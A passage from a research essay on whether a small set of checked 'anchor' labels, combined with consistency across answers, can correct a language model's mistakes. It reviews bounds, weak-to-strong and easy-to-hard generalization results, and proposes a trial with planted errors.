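where L is the length of the description in bits. They prove that, with probability 1 − δ, the accuracy of the chosen set over all the questions is at least

1 − √((4L* + 2.89 + 2 log₂(1/δ)) / N)

where L* is the number of bits needed to describe the true answers. The guarantee depends on how surprising the truth is to the pretrained model.

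This also helps explain why errors with a common cause are easier to correct. Suppose the model gives the true answer a probability of only 1 per cent on each of 50 questions, and the other questions add almost nothing to the length. If learning one true answer doesn't affect the rest, describing all 50 true answers takes 332 bits. If learning the first raises the probability of each of the others to 90 per cent, it takes only 14 bits. With δ = 0.05, guaranteeing 90 per cent accuracy takes about 134,000 checks in the first case and 6,800 in the second. The bound is far too loose for planning, but the first total is about 20 times the second.

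The theory favours a pretrained model because its code is the best available approximation to the process that produces the true answers. Qiu and colleagues prove that, among penalties of this kind, the one based on the closest approximation gives the best lower bound on accuracy in very unlucky cases. They point out that this doesn't make that penalty the best method in practice, and they didn't compare it with other regularizers.

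The assumption fails where the training text repeats a mistake. The true answer then takes many bits, and the formula may score the mistake higher even when an anchor contradicts it. Suppose there are 10,000 anchors, L is 100, and correcting a mistake adds 6.6 bits. Leaving one anchor wrong lowers the first term by 0.0001, but correcting it raises the penalty by 0.0032. The mistake would therefore score higher until about 33 anchors contradicted it. To avoid this, a checker should treat anchors as fixed and use consistency only for the other answers. Even then, an anchor helps with its neighbours only if the model connects them.

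An experiment by Qiu and colleagues gives some support to the general idea. They asked GPT-5 for honest solutions to hard mathematics problems and for convincing but wrong ones, then scored both with a very small model. When the small model judged each solution separately, it gave the wrong ones higher scores. The honest solutions scored higher when the score measured how well solutions to about five related problems predicted each other. Comparing solutions therefore exposed errors that the small model missed when judging them separately, although mistakes made on request may be easier to expose than sincere ones.

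In another experiment, they had a model with 1 billion parameters repeatedly answer each of 100 mathematics questions, using its answers to other questions as examples. Accuracy rose from 25 to 36 per cent over 40 rounds. The best round in each run averaged 46 per cent, but finding that round requires an answer key, and the highest of 40 noisy scores overstates the model's accuracy.

Qiu and colleagues also conjecture that the number of unlabelled questions should be similar to the effective number of labelled ones, because too many unlabelled questions can overwhelm the labels. Sparse anchoring needs far more unlabelled questions than labelled ones. That is compatible with the conjecture only if the relevant part of the pretraining text counts as a large supply of labels, which is least plausible for facts that the text gets wrong.

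### How accuracy changes with the number of labels

Few studies vary the number of true labels while also using consistency, but several cover part of the question. Wen and colleagues studied reward models, which predict which of two replies people prefer. In their work, 5,000 unlabelled pairs beat 512 human-labelled pairs by 6 per cent with Claude 4 Sonnet and by 15 per cent with the weaker Claude 3.5 Haiku. With 5,000 human labels, Sonnet did better than without labels. It scored 0.66 on two hard sets of questions where most of the other reward models scored close to chance.

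Shrivastava and colleagues found a similar limit. On the tasks they tested, correct labels improved accuracy by about 10 points with more than ten times as many training examples. The unsupervised methods mostly gained nothing, and some fell to near chance. Matching the accuracy reached with a small set of true labels is therefore a modest achievement, because those labels may also have done little more than show the model what the task was.

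*How Many Labels Does a Language Need?* (2026) gives fuller curves for classifying text in African languages. These labels concern topic and sentiment instead of truth, but they show how much the task can matter:

| Labels in the language | News topics, share of full-data score | Sentiment, share of full-data score |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 72% | 63% |
| 400 | 90% | 78% |

When a language had only 25 labels of its own, adding labels from other languages raised the score by 0.20 for news and 0.08 for sentiment. The benefit had disappeared by 800 labels. Relations between languages therefore made up for some of the missing labels when labels were few.

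A weaker teacher model can also supply more labels, as in the setting for which Lang and colleagues derived their expansion condition. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025) varies the number of these labels in a toy model. With 75, the student fitted them perfectly but was no better than its teacher on new examples. With 2,000 it became better than its teacher, and with 20,000 it improved sooner but then got worse as training continued.

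*Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) adds a form of consistency by averaging a weak model's labels across a graph of questions. It uses the averaged labels for questions the student model seems unable to answer. The possible gain is large, since on three tasks the weak model was 10 to 11 points behind a strong model trained on true labels. But averaging over neighbours can't remove an error that they share. *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Reasoning under Limited Supervision* (2026) has a model answer each unlabelled question several times and uses agreement between the answers as a sign of reliability. The paper doesn't claim that agreement guarantees a correct answer, and a firmly held false belief would also produce agreement.

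### Easy anchors for hard questions

People will usually check easy claims first because they take less work to check, so it matters whether labels on easy questions help with hard ones. Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*. They used the results of thousands of language models to sort the questions in each of six benchmarks into ten groups by difficulty, then trained seven models on one group at a time.

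Training helped most on questions close in difficulty to the training questions. The benefit shrank as the gap grew, and sometimes the model did worse than before training. Earlier results conflict, and one 2024 study found that training on easy examples worked almost as well as training on hard ones when models were tested on hard questions. Kordi and colleagues suggest that human ratings of difficulty may explain some of the conflict, because those ratings correlated weakly with how hard the questions were for models. A checker therefore can't assume that an anchor that looks easy is close in difficulty, for the model, to other questions that look easy.

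The form of a question can matter even more. In *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026), training on easy planning problems usually helped with harder ones in the same form. It had almost no benefit, and sometimes did harm, when the same procedures appeared in a different form.

Most of these trials use one task at a time and report average accuracy. Their labels come from the same task as the test questions or from an easier one. A checked fact about Roman history may have to correct a mistake about chemistry, and average accuracy doesn't show whether it did.

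Errors can also differ greatly when accuracy is similar, as they did for Phi-3-mini and the DeepSeek model on BBH, so researchers have to record individual errors.

### A trial that could settle the question

A decisive trial would use errors whose causes and extent the researchers know. They could start with 4,000 statements, 100 in each of 40 subjects, and check every answer independently. They would then plant errors by training the model on varied documents, as Slocum and colleagues did, and confirm which answers each error had changed.

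Suppose they plant 100 errors that affect one statement each, 10 that each affect ten statements on a topic, one that affects an entire subject, and one that affects four statements in each of 25 subjects. The last might be a wrong rule for converting dates between calendars. Each kind makes 100 statements wrong, so the planted errors make 400 wrong in total. The table shows the chance that randomly chosen anchors include at least one statement affected by a particular error.

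| Extent of the error | 30 anchors | 100 anchors | 300 anchors |
|---|---|---|---|
| One statement | 0.8% | 2.5% | 7.5% |
| Ten statements on one topic | 7% | 22% | 54% |
| 100 statements in one subject | 53% | 92% | More than 99.9% |
| 100 statements across 25 subjects | 53% | 92% | More than 99.9% |

On average, 100 anchors would directly correct 10 of the 400 wrong statements. Any further repairs would have to come from relations between beliefs. If the method repaired only the two widest errors, accuracy would rise from 90 to 95 per cent, but every isolated error would remain, except the few that the anchors corrected directly. The researchers should therefore record, for each unchecked statement, whether the method repaired an error, left an error in place or made a correct answer wrong.

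Repeats of the trial would use 0, 10, 30, 100, 300 and 1,000 anchors, in several copies of the model with different planted errors. Some would draw anchors from every subject, and others only from easy questions or from half of the subjects. The latter would show whether a correction reaches subjects that nobody has checked.

Several comparisons would help to explain the results. A run with no anchors would measure how much improvement comes from consistency alone. A run with random labels in place of the true ones would measure how much comes from showing the model the task, and a run with anchors but no consistency would measure how much comes from ordinary training on labelled examples. The researchers should also plant some true facts, as Slocum and colleagues did.

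These trials could also compare expert checks with cheaper ones. *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation* (2024) sets a price for each kind of label, and in one comparison a weak label costs a tenth as much as a good one. At those prices, a trial could test whether 100 good labels correct more errors than 1,000 weak ones for the same budget.

Planted errors can show whether a method finds a common cause when there is one, but not how often a model's own mistakes have common causes, because the researchers chose how widely each planted error spread. The same trial should therefore also track the mistakes the model already made on the 4,000 statements. If 100 anchors repaired most of the widespread planted errors but hardly any of the original ones, the method would work, but the model's own mistakes would mostly be separate or consistent in ways the method can't detect.
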